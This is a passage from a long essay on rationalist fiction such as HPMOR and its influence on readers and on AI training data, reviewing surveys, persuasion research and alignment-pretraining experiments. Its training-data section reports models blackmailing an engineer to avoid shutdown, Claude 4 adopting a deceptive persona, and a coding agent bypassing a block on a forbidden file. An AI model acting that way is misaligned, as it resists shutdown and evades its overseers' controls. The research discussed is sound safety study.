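These figures cover only people who chose to take part. Samin sent HPMOR only to winners who asked for it, and some had already read it. People who fill in a feedback form about a free book probably liked it more than those who don't. The LessWrong surveys are also self-selected. In 2023, 84 percent of respondents who gave an opinion said that LessWrong had been actively good for the world, as one would expect from people who still used the site.

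Surveys of LessWrong don't include people who read a few chapters of HPMOR and disliked its hero, or people who joined the forum because of the novel and left a year later. The experience may have lowered some of these people's opinion of AI safety. If the novel put off talented students who would otherwise have become interested through a university course, that is a loss to the field, and nobody has counted how many such students there were.

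The surveys can also miss people who did stay. Alexander noticed in 2012 that many of his friends in the community hadn't heard of that year's survey until he told them, because they spent their time at meetups or in chat rooms. Respondents who came through a friend may also be there because of HPMOR, if the friend had read it. These omissions make the novel's influence look smaller than it was, but the surveys also leave out people it repelled, which makes its influence look more favorable.

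The hardest question is what would have happened without HPMOR. A teenager who enjoys a very long novel about a boy applying the scientific method to magic is already unusual. He may have friends who read LessWrong, and he might well have found Alexander's blog a year later. The case for the novel is strongest where there were few other routes into the community. This counts in favor of Samin's claim about Russia, where a student who read little English had fewer ways to find it. In the Bay Area, the novel may often have only brought people in sooner.

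Arriving earlier can still matter, because a student who starts thinking about AI at 16 can choose a relevant degree, while someone who starts at 26 may already have a different career. Whether the result is useful depends on one's view of the work. If someone read HPMOR and then took a job at a leading AI company, people who think such companies are safer with worried employees would call that a success. People who think AI companies shouldn't be building the technology at all would call it a failure.

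Samin's spare copies would have allowed a better test. He could have sent the novel to a randomly chosen half of the olympiad winners and asked all of them several years later what they were doing. But a trial this small would probably have missed even a doubling in the number of recruits. Suppose that 1 percent of winners go into AI safety without the book and 2 percent with it. With 750 people in each group, he would expect about 7 or 8 recruits in one and 15 in the other, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. The novel is also free online, so winners who weren't sent a copy could still read it, and the trial would measure only what a printed copy adds.

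## Can an invented story support a real belief?

People who came to worry about AI after reading a novel may be right to worry, but the events of the novel can't justify the worry. Yudkowsky made this point before he wrote any of the stories that brought them to the subject. He uses the term "fictional evidence" for an invented event that someone treats, knowingly or not, as showing what happens in reality. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the idea to a talk he gave in 2003. Yudkowsky set out the full argument in October 2007, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

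When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People talked about the war with the machines as if it had happened on another planet, and asked whether it would happen here too, though nobody thought the films were true. A screenwriter had invented that war because it would be fun to watch. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, though this may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots.

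He thinks allowing for the taste for heroes isn't enough, because a storyteller can never write "I don't know." An honest forecast gives probabilities for several possibilities, which makes a terrible story. In his parody of one, the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent.

He also worried about which possibilities people consider in the first place. Suppose a detailed scenario starts with odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, and each "bit" of evidence doubles the odds. After 98 bits they are 1 to 4, and eight more bits bring them to 64 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth discussing, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the step of gathering it.

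Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that Vinge didn't expect brain implants to make people much smarter. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending a fictional person. He could properly have said only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to Vinge's forecast.

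A story can be slight evidence of what its author thinks. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10 percent chance and believes a well-informed author would be twice as likely to write a particular plot if the claim were true than if it were false. Reading that plot should raise the reader's odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18 percent. But if the author would have written the plot either way because it is exciting, the reader has no reason to change the odds. Yudkowsky has stated his opinions about AI in many essays, so people who have read those essays learn almost nothing more about his opinions from his fiction.

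### Why he wrote stories anyway

In January 2008, a critic's blog post, *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, passed on a complaint that committed futurists had started to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. The critic took these futurists to include Yudkowsky, who was publishing his own science fiction story, *Three Worlds Collide*, a year later.

He could reasonably answer that he objected to treating a plot as data, and that a story can explain an idea, or show that something is possible, without being data. The parody about the discus is itself fiction, and readers can understand its point about probability without believing in the hero or his Space Monsters.

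But the answer doesn't address his other worry, that remembered fictions "do your thinking for you" even when nobody believes them, because they come to mind first. That applies as much to CelestAI as to the Terminator. A reader of *On Fleshling Safety* turned the term against him, arguing that letting the plot prove one robot right sneaked evidence into a dialogue meant as nonfiction. I would be surprised if he disagreed with the principle.

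### The charge that doom came from fan fiction

The LessWrong user noosphere89 has made the bluntest case against the community's fiction, crediting the insight to the alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and to John David Pressman (JDP).

1. Many people who worry about AI doom came to LessWrong through HPMOR and *Friendship is Optimal*.
2. They took assumptions about AI from such stories, and the forum had nothing like the discipline of a science to correct them.
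3. How AI behaves in a story has almost no connection with how it will behave in reality.
4. The case for doom therefore deserves little credence, and it is fine to think that the classic danger almost certainly doesn't exist.

The first step is half right. HPMOR did bring in a large share of LessWrong's users, but other fiction brought in very few.

The second step is the weakest, because HPMOR contains no AI. Its closest equivalent is the legend about Atlantis, which takes up part of one chapter. A reader who picked up detailed beliefs about AI after HPMOR most likely got them from the essays it advertised. One self-described "doomer" who replied had deliberately never read it, and another person called the whole claim clearly false. noosphere89 then accepted that the second person's circle didn't rely on fan fiction for its research, but still suspected that many non-experts on the forum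 did. That is plausible, and a survey could test it by measuring whether people who arrived through HPMOR are more worried than people who arrived some other way, although the novel may also attract people already inclined to worry.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the rest were true, because how someone came by a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Throwing out a bad reason only returns a person to the confidence they would have had without it. If a reader would have put the risk at 10 percent without the stories and now puts it at 40, she should go back to 10, not to zero.

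Where a belief came from does matter when people treat the number of believers as evidence. If a thousand people worry about AI because of the same book, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than the author's opinion. Iceman's retraction shows that even an author can change his mind.

The same claims have a long history outside fiction. In 2008, before either fan fiction existed, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Anyone who rejects the idea has to answer the arguments in that debate and in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But this reply defends the belief better than it defends how people came to hold it, because the existence of a good argument doesn't show that it persuaded most believers.

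Skeptics also tell stories. Hanson, who doubted that one AI would race ahead, opened the debate with "Fund UberTool?", which asks whether readers would invest in an imaginary company that plans to grow by using its tools to improve one another. The counter-parable about Oneicus and Twoicus is also a skeptic's story. These stories can make a point well, but they have no more value as data than Yudkowsky's.

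### Do absorbed readers argue back less?

A subtler objection is that stories make readers less critical. Someone absorbed in a novel wants to know what happens next, so she may accept assumptions about AI that she would have questioned in an essay, and still believe them after she finishes.

The classic evidence comes from *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000). In one of its experiments, 69 students read about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. The students then rated how absorbed they had been and, at the end, circled any "false notes" in the text. The more absorbed half circled 4.13 on average, compared with 10.52 for the less absorbed half. Students who enjoyed thinking circled about as many as those who didn't, which is evidence against the assumption that clever readers are immune to a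 story's influence.

Green and Brock told some students that a story was journalism and others that the same story was fiction. In most comparisons, the label didn't affect how absorbed the students were or what they believed afterward. Labeling a story as fiction may therefore do less than one would hope to keep it from influencing readers' beliefs.

The study didn't control how absorbed each student became, so some may have lost interest because the story rang false to them. Green and Brock had tried to reduce absorption by asking some students to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old, but this lowered it only slightly and didn't reliably change beliefs. In a later experiment with 258 people, similar instructions reduced both absorption and the story's effect on beliefs. The story was also adapted from a true account, so the readers who circled least were less suspicious but not necessarily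 wrong.

Later research has found smaller effects. *Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) combined nine experiments that compared stories with other messages. Stories met less resistance by 0.21 standard deviations, which means the average person who got a story resisted less than about 58 percent of those who got another message. If there were no difference, that figure would be 50 percent.

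Even the direction of a story's effect isn't dependable. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, gave three groups of Americans either a story about a couple struggling to find childcare or a plain argument for the same policies. The story led to more arguing back than the plain argument did, by 0.16 standard deviations among 1,747 members of the public and 0.32 among 297 state legislators. It made no clear difference among 500 people recruited online. The story still won over some members of the public who had opposed the policies, so a story can persuade people who are arguing with it.

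Stories change beliefs a little. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that match it, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation between people. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) examined 30 reviews and found mixed evidence on whether stories persuade people better than statistics do. The finding closest to AI risk is about the environment, where *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) reports that stories raise people's sense of danger.

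Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on fiction about AI. The stories in these studies usually take minutes to read, whereas someone can spend months with HPMOR, which might make the effect much larger. But HPMOR's readers spent those months analyzing the plot and its flaws in public, so they had hardly stopped looking for mistakes. I think the research supports a mild suspicion of one's own reactions to a gripping story, but it falls far short of explaining a whole community's beliefs.

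### HPMOR as marketing

The economist James Miller, who knew Yudkowsky and had given money to his institute, described HPMOR in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising* as an "excellent marketing strategy." Yudkowsky wanted to warn people about an apocalypse that sounded like pseudoscience, and most strangers would have dismissed the warning. If he first taught them to reason well, through a story they enjoyed, they might consider it fairly. Miller approved because he thought Yudkowsky was right about AI. He also called the strategy "profoundly arrogant," since it assumes that people who become more rational will come to agree with Yudkowsky.

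A hostile piece in the New Statesman (2025) also starts from the fact that commenters on Yudkowsky's blog weren't convinced, and presents the novel as another product of his efforts to win people over.

Changing one step turns Miller's praise into a criticism. In the changed version, readers learn something true about the 2-4-6 task, come to trust the teacher, and then believe him about AI because of that trust, without weighing the argument.

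Yudkowsky was open about the connection. According to Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, he told readers that the novel was only a shadow of the Sequences, and joked that Hermione would be sad if they didn't help to spread rationality. He also linked the publication schedule to donations. When someone offered the institute $10,000, he asked for details to work out how close the total was to the threshold for releasing chapters faster. One annoyed fan called the novel "a thinly veiled commercial for the author's blog/institute."

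Some readers saw this and didn't mind. One blogger, who had found Yudkowsky's other writing not entertaining enough, read ten chapters of the novel. In a 2010 post, also titled *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the blogger described it as an "author tract" and greatly enjoyed it. For that reader at least, the marketing worked as Miller said it would, without deception.

The best defense of HPMOR is that it teaches skills readers can use to question its author, including how to look for results that would prove him wrong. An author who wanted only obedient readers would be foolish to teach them this. But lessons about bias can also give readers an excuse to dismiss anyone who disagrees, and readers may test every claim except the ones the author cares about most.

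In the preface, Yudkowsky gives readers some help by separating the science, which he says is all real, from the characters' opinions, which may not be his. But su3su2u1 found mistakes in the science, so readers should have checked that too.

### Three uses of a story

A story **illustrates** an idea if it helps someone understand it. It **proves something possible** if it gives a consistent case that someone had ruled out. It **supports a probability** only if it comes with evidence from outside the story about how often such things happen.

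| Use | What the reader should be able to do | Where it works | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrating | State the idea without the plot and apply it to a new case | The 2-4-6 task | Harry's eraser, which yields to timeless physics |
| Proving possible | Check each step without taking the author's word for it | Demski's forecasting machine, since one can calculate how its answer could ruin a bank | The vials in *That Alien Message*, which work because Yudkowsky wrote that they did |
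| Supporting a probability | Point to cases or measurements outside the story | *AI 2027* on coding tests and revenue, which people have since checked | *AI 2027* on what Agent-4 wants |

CelestAI shows that it is logically possible for a mind to understand people's values perfectly and serve them badly. This answers someone who says such a mind makes no sense, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one. A reader needs to know something about real machines to judge that.

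People usually go wrong by treating what is possible as probable. Vivid detail makes this mistake easier, although each added detail makes the story less likely to be true. Readers can catch the mistake by imagining the opposite ending. If the humans in *That Alien Message* discovered that they live in a simulation and were content to stay there instead of escaping, the story would still be consistent. Neither version helps a reader decide how likely a real AI is to want to escape.

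## Stories as training data for AI

Stories about AIs that turn against their makers might make real AIs more likely to do the same, because language models learn from text that includes such stories. This possible effect is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Gwern Branwen based the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* on this idea. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised it as a practical concern in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*.

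When a model faces a situation that its training as an assistant didn't cover, it may fall back on how AIs behave in the text it was trained on. If those AIs mostly lie and resist being shut down, the model may do so too.

Turner noticed that many of the faults researchers find in models closely match ones people had already described online. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives his possible explanations: the writers predicted correctly, researchers find only what they look for, or the writing helped cause the behavior. He called the problem "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real. A science fiction writer who commented on the article preferred the first explanation, because a real AI could have the same reasons as a fictional one to avoid being switched off.

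The clearest example from a commercial model involves research rather than fiction. Anthropic reported that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own experiments, probably because it had learned from published transcripts of them. The company had to take extra steps to remove the persona.

### Models that read about good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They trained several models whose training data differed only in its text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

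Researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed nearly everything about AI, including villains such as HAL 9000, by replacing about 9 percent of the documents. They trained other models on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs faced important decisions and chose badly or well. The synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the total and included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots.

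The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a safe action and a harmful one that would, for example, help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown. Claude had written the questions from texts on AI safety. One text was *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4's plan for its successor inspired a question about whose values the next model should have. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions. The rest came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

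| What the model read | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions | First set again, after training as an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus bad AIs throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus good AIs throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Ordinary text plus bad AIs at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
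| Ordinary text plus good AIs at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The last column is for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Good examples had a large effect, which extended to questions they weren't written for and survived later training. The evidence on bad examples is less clear. A model that chose at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent could mean only that the model had lost a slight preference for the safe one. The 74 percent result is much better evidence that training on text about bad AIs can make a model choose badly. But the model trained on such text throughout ended up safer after assistant training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away if a model learns early to recognize it.

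Harmless further training also partly reversed the improvement from assistant training, according to the team's Alignment Forum post on *Alignment Pretraining*. A small model's answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of what a capable agent would do.

### Does the effect last in larger models?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy was trained on about 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on as many about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to solve math and programming problems, without any safety training.

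The three copies scored in the expected order on Tice's questions, but with smaller gaps between them. In most of the chat tests, the copy trained on text about bad AIs did about as well as the one trained on text about good AIs. The bad-AI copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare and worse on a test of whether it would resort to blackmail. The training made no significant difference overall when the copies carried out tasks as agents. Both copies did at least as well in the chat tests as the copy that hadn't been trained on text about AI, so OpenAI suggests that making AI safety more prominent may help, whether the AIs in the stories are good or bad.

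In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined how easily later training overrides what a model has learned from text. They invented a shipping business in which a dispatcher chooses crews either by following a charter of fair rules or by maximizing profit. One large model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

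The researchers then replaced 164 of the practice examples with ones that put profit first. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation. A model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers also changed its behavior after a few opposite examples, but less sharply.

This suggests that stories in the training data matter most when later training leaves a model's motives undetermined. If so, a modest amount of good later training may be enough to override the influence of stories about hostile AIs, and stories about kind AIs may offer little protection if later training rewards other behavior.

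### Anthropic's stories of well-behaved AI

The most encouraging results for fiction as training data come from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They were trying to fix a problem Anthropic had found the year before. In an invented test, models often tried to blackmail an engineer after reading in a company's email that he was about to shut them down and was having an affair.

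The researchers mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and gave the model no practice at using tools on its own. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. It had "most likely" learned this from science fiction. In a related test, a Claude model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which supports the idea that it was playing a character it didn't identify with.

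Researchers had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories made harmful behavior significantly less common, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Many of the stories narrate a character's thoughts as it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation, so the model can learn the reasons for an action as well as the action. The researchers don't know whether including these thoughts matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

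The experiments don't establish that "internet text that portrays AI as evil" caused the harmful behavior, though Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming it. Good stories could improve a model's behavior even if bad stories hadn't caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also got better results than with stories by training Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises people facing ethical dilemmas. Harmful behavior, averaged over three tests, fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent.

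A story may affect a model even if it has no AI in it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. Afterward, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. In other experiments, models picked up more habits from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones were more like an AI assistant.

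If this holds for longer fiction, people who worry about the Terminator's influence on AI may have more reason to worry about Professor Quirrell in HPMOR, who teaches Harry brilliantly for most of a year and then tries to kill him. But those short stories came at the end of the model's training, whereas a chapter of HPMOR is a tiny part of the data used much earlier.

### Five thousand novels with a friendly AI

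Aaron Silverbook's project, Hyperstition AI, produces fiction mainly for machines to read. A hyperstition is a fiction that helps make itself true. On the project's Manifund funding page, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guesses that a training set has about a trillion words, including a billion words of fiction about AI. He thinks the AI misbehaves in about 70 percent of that fiction, which gives 700 million words about bad AIs and 300 million about good ones. A model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars. Five thousand such books would add 500 million words about good AIs, enough to outnumber the words about bad ones if AI companies used all the books.

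Scott Alexander gave $5,000 to Silverbook's project, although he had helped write a skeptical post about the idea. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* quotes his explanation of the grant. Silverbook first released 500 novels, and in *Hyperstition progress report* he compares the method to diluting pollution. *Silicon Morality Plays* announces that all 5,000 novels are finished and that some people at AI labs are experimenting with them. The novels retell out-of-copyright plots because models are bad at knowing when to end a story. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a supportive AI companion who doesn't turn evil.

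rhorst, in *Machining Friction*, calls the texts schematic and formulaic, and guesses that they are "mind-numbingly dull." The critic allows that literary quality isn't the point, since the novels only have to convey a pattern of good behavior. Silverbook does seem to care about quality, because the *‘fiction by AI’ tag* on Gwern Branwen's website lists a Hyperstition AI "Unslop Contest" that he and Branwen created in 2026. Silverbook's funding page had cited Branwen's own takeover story as an example of what models shouldn't be learning from.

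Tice and colleagues tested fiction of this kind as training data, and thank Silverbook's team for stories. One of their collections had 5,219 public-domain stories with a good AI added, including a version of Huckleberry Finn. Another had about 29,000 shorter stories about a virtuous being. Both did much worse than documents the researchers had written around their test questions. This may be because most of a novel is plot and scenery, because its AI rarely faces the choices in the test, or because the models were too small to generalize from the stories.

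That seems to conflict with Anthropic's success, but the two experiments differed in almost every way. The public-domain stories averaged about 170,000 tokens, whereas one set of Anthropic's stories averaged about 2,500 and focused on how the AI thinks. I suspect length is the main weakness of Silverbook's plan, though nobody has compared long and short stories using the same model and test.

### Why the community's own fiction may hardly matter

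In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, AI Futures Project answers people who think it shouldn't publish scenarios like *AI 2027*. One of its replies is that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean."

HPMOR and *Project Lawful* together have about 2.5 million words, most of them not about AI. Even if all of them described hostile AIs, they would make up about a third of 1 percent of the hostile-AI fiction in Silverbook's estimate. Their share of a trillion-word training set would be about 1/4,000 of the 1 percent share of bad examples that Tice and colleagues added. If the effect shrinks in proportion, the six-point rise in harmful choices in that study would become about 0.0015 points.

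The effect might not shrink in proportion, because people quote and discuss a famous story in many other places. AI Futures Project also concedes that if *AI 2027* proved eerily accurate, an AI might identify with the AI in that story rather than with R2-D2 or the Terminator. An expert told the team that writing about a specific, named model was more worrying than writing about AIs in general. The case of Claude 4 and the published transcripts fits that concern.

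If stories turn out to be harmful, AI companies could leave them out of the training data, but Tice's team doesn't expect to recommend this. As one member explains in a LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained on nothing about misaligned AI would understand the subject badly, so it would be less useful for safety research or for advising policymakers. The benefit would also be small. In models trained on text about good AIs and then trained as assistants, removing the other text about AI lowered harmful choices only from 9 to 7 percent. Turner has suggested labeling bad examples so that a model can learn about them without imitating them. The case is stronger for removing descriptions of developers' security measures, since these could teach a model how to avoid being caught.

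AI Futures Project mainly objects that rewards in later training influence a model more than the text it was trained on earlier. Rewards for finishing difficult tasks could produce an AI like Agent-4 even if every AI in that text behaved perfectly. The post describes a coding agent that was told not to edit an important file. The agent edited it anyway, and when its access was blocked, it wrote a separate program to get around the block.

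The experiments since then mostly support this view. Geodesic Research, the organization behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now considers long training on rewards a likely cause of misbehavior in the most advanced models. It hopes that training on good text beforehand will make models more resistant. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their stories would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. Rewards can also improve behavior directly, and *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports broad improvements from rewarding beneficial behavior in realistic situations. But a reader of AI Futures Project's post objected that it was too dismissive of what happens when a model faces a situation its later training didn't cover, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail test has since strengthened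 that objection.

No published experiment seems to have isolated how HPMOR, *Friendship is Optimal* or any other work of this community's fiction affects a model. Tice and colleagues came closest, using *AI 2027* as one of many sources of questions. When they removed text about AI, they also removed journalism, research and popular science fiction. A commenter on Turner's essay suggested testing the effect more directly by training a small model on Yudkowsky's writing or on short stories about misaligned AI and seeing whether it became more misaligned. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that it would be more useful to scatter such text through a model's early training. That would be closer to how these stories normally appear in training data, but the effect of a few novels would probably be far too small to measure.

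## Heroes, saviours and ideology: what critics see in the fiction

Critics of this fiction worry more about its effect on people than its effect on AI models. They argue that the stories have taught a small community to see itself as the few who can save the world, and that people who believe this are easy to exploit and hard to correct. The legend of Atlantis in HPMOR, where a handful of people work on the one problem that matters while everyone else ignores them, gives this argument some support, but the passage readers took most to heart is about school bullies.

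### Heroic responsibility

In chapter 75 of HPMOR, Hermione says the responsible way to deal with bullies is to tell Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry answers that this is only what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do. He proposes a different standard, heroic responsibility, under which "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." LessWrong's *heroic responsibility* quotes the speech, in which Harry says it doesn't matter that Hermione followed the school rules, that someone else was in charge or that she tried her best. He says her job isn't finished until the other girls are permanently safe.

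A reader who takes this seriously has to judge herself by results rather than effort. She may still tell the teacher, but she has to find out whether the teacher acted and, if not, try something else. If a rule stands in the way, she has to decide for herself whether to break it.

Following up is usually good advice. A nurse who reports a wrong dose and then makes sure that someone has corrected it does better than one who only fills in the form. Harry's attitude to rules is riskier, and the risk grows with the number of people who share it. Suppose twenty people are each considering the same drastic and irreversible act, which would in fact be a mistake. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the stakes justify it, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

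1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Rules and shared authority help stop the most mistaken person from deciding for everyone. That problem hardly arises in HPMOR, which has only one Harry. It also matters much less when an unnecessary act does little harm, as when twenty people each check that McGonagall knows about a bully and only try her patience.

Some readers similarly objected that a few people with destructive values could ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. Others replied that people also use their own judgment when they choose to follow a rule. That is true, but people can still choose to trust their judgment less before doing something they can't undo.

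The speech can also be hard on the person who believes it. In HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes*, the producer of the audio version says the chapter was hard for him "because I am not a hero or a god." His parents had taught him the same idea, and he had kept to it, perhaps foolishly, while watching the news. He finds some relief in a Reddit comment from a thread whose replies Yudkowsky had endorsed. According to the comment, it doesn't matter whose fault something is, and responsibility means only what you are willing to do about it.

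This is a kinder idea than the one in the speech, which does use the word "fault." Harry comes closer to it after the troll attack, when he tells McGonagall that there is no point in blaming a part of a system that you can't change. But he concludes that he can usefully blame only himself, which makes everyone around him sound like machinery. Hermione, to whom he gave the speech, disagrees with him to the end, and her dying words are "Not your fault."

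The phrase has become part of the community's vocabulary. LessWrong files essays under it, including *On saving the world* (2014) by Soares and *Hero Licensing* (2017), a dialogue in which Yudkowsky appears as a character and defends his ambitions for HPMOR. The oldest essay on the list dates from January 2008, two years before HPMOR began, so the novel seems to have given a name and a memorable scene to an attitude the community already had.

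### The wish to become a god

Unlike most of the critics, the writer Tara Isabella Burton bases her argument on the text of the novel. Her essay *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023) is mainly about "postrationalists," people who left the rationalist community or related communities because they missed beauty, ritual and religion. She thinks they have kept more of their old outlook than they realize. In her view, both groups believe in "human godliness," the idea that people create the world around them as well as receive it.

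Her evidence about the rationalists comes from HPMOR, which she considers perhaps their most effective recruiting text. The LessWrong surveys are consistent with that. She quotes Harry's ambition to "discover the laws of magic and become a god" and a passage about a distant future in which humanity has spread among the stars and children weep when they learn that death ever existed. She concludes that the novel promises readers they can become more than human.

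The first quotation expresses one boy's ambition for himself, while the second, Harry's thought as he destroys a Dementor, expresses a hope for everyone. A person can want to end death, as people once wanted to end smallpox, without expecting to rule over anybody. Burton could fairly reply that living forever among the stars is a large part of what people have always meant by being godlike. Her reading is convincing about the future the novel presents as good for humanity, but less convincing about how it portrays Harry. The narrator eventually calls him an idiot, and Voldemort's Vow forbids him to take chances with the world.

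The charge of self-mythology has a better basis in Yudkowsky's remark to Gretta that he sometimes describes Harry as himself at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off." Harry is therefore partly a self-portrait, and dath ilan takes this further by imagining a whole world of people like Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky counts the missing brakes as one of Harry's flaws. He remembers that his younger self charged ahead and made mistakes, but also got some things right that others got wrong.

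In the same interview, Yudkowsky separates heroism from the wish to be a hero. He says Hermione is performing a role when she founds a society to promote heroic equality for witches and asks how she can become a hero. He sees real heroism when she runs into actual bullying and stops it without much thought. This is a good criticism of anyone who wants to save the world mainly to be the person who saved it. The adults' lessons are less balanced. According to Yudkowsky, McGonagall's error is that she mostly tries to keep the children under control, and she comes to see this as a flaw and changes. But a teacher has good reason to keep children under control when there is a troll in the school.

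Burton also describes the appeal of belonging to "a group of brilliant, committed young heroes" who would save humanity together. She interviewed Tyler Alterman, who used to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He had screened potential friends for qualities that would make them good allies in work on existential risk, and he reconsidered only after depression and illness left him unable to work. His experience has more to do with effective altruism than with any novel, but it shows how this self-image can harm people who never join anything resembling a cult.

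### Critics of the ideology

Other well-known critics focus more on the community's ideas than on its stories. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share people, money and a vision of utopia through technology, and that this vision descends from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, rationalists who hope to save humanity have inherited eugenic ideas about which humans are worth having.

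This argument is about who influenced whom, and it would be equally strong or weak if nobody had written HPMOR. It explains what people with shared influences have in common better than it explains their disagreements. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of advanced AI, while others with the same intellectual influences are building it as fast as they can. The origins of an idea also don't settle whether a particular warning is correct.

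Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) comes closer to the charge about saviors. According to Farrell's *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026), Becker's book opens with Yudkowsky and his hopes for perfect health and immortality. Becker describes people who expect a glorious future if humanity gets AI right and extinction if it gets AI wrong. He thinks they would rather dream of escaping physical limits than face the difficult political choices those limits impose. Pressman, who is much closer to the community, similarly complains that its fiction trained readers to expect either heaven or hell.

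Farrell compares these people to the alchemists who persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to waste his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone. He recommends the book to anyone who wants to know how AI "works as myth," and traces the ideas to a mixture of analytic philosophy and science fiction, with the novelist Vernor Vinge among their originators. Fiction is important to this account, but mostly older fiction by professional writers. The comparison with alchemy works better against promises about AI than against warnings. Rudolf's alchemists never made gold, but AI is a working technology, as Farrell acknowledges, and a technology can be dangerous even if some of the people who worry about it also believe in myths.

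The title of Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2016) refers to two things connected with LessWrong. Neoreaction is a movement that wants to replace democracy with rule by something like a king or chief executive. The basilisk comes from a LessWrong post about a future AI that might punish people who knew it was possible and didn't help create it. In an excerpt published by Eruditorum Press, Sandifer introduces Yudkowsky as one of her "three main characters," alongside the neoreactionary writers Mencius Moldbug and Nick Land.

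Some rationalists took the book as an attempt to smear them by association. Sandifer replied in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary and has explicitly rejected the philosophy. She calls him a "fun crackpot" and says she put him in the book because she needed someone who wasn't evil. But she thinks the two movements overlapped. Moldbug used to comment on Overcoming Bias, he and Yudkowsky both received money from the investor Peter Thiel, and a noticeable part of the early LessWrong community was openly neoreactionary or willing to take such ideas seriously.

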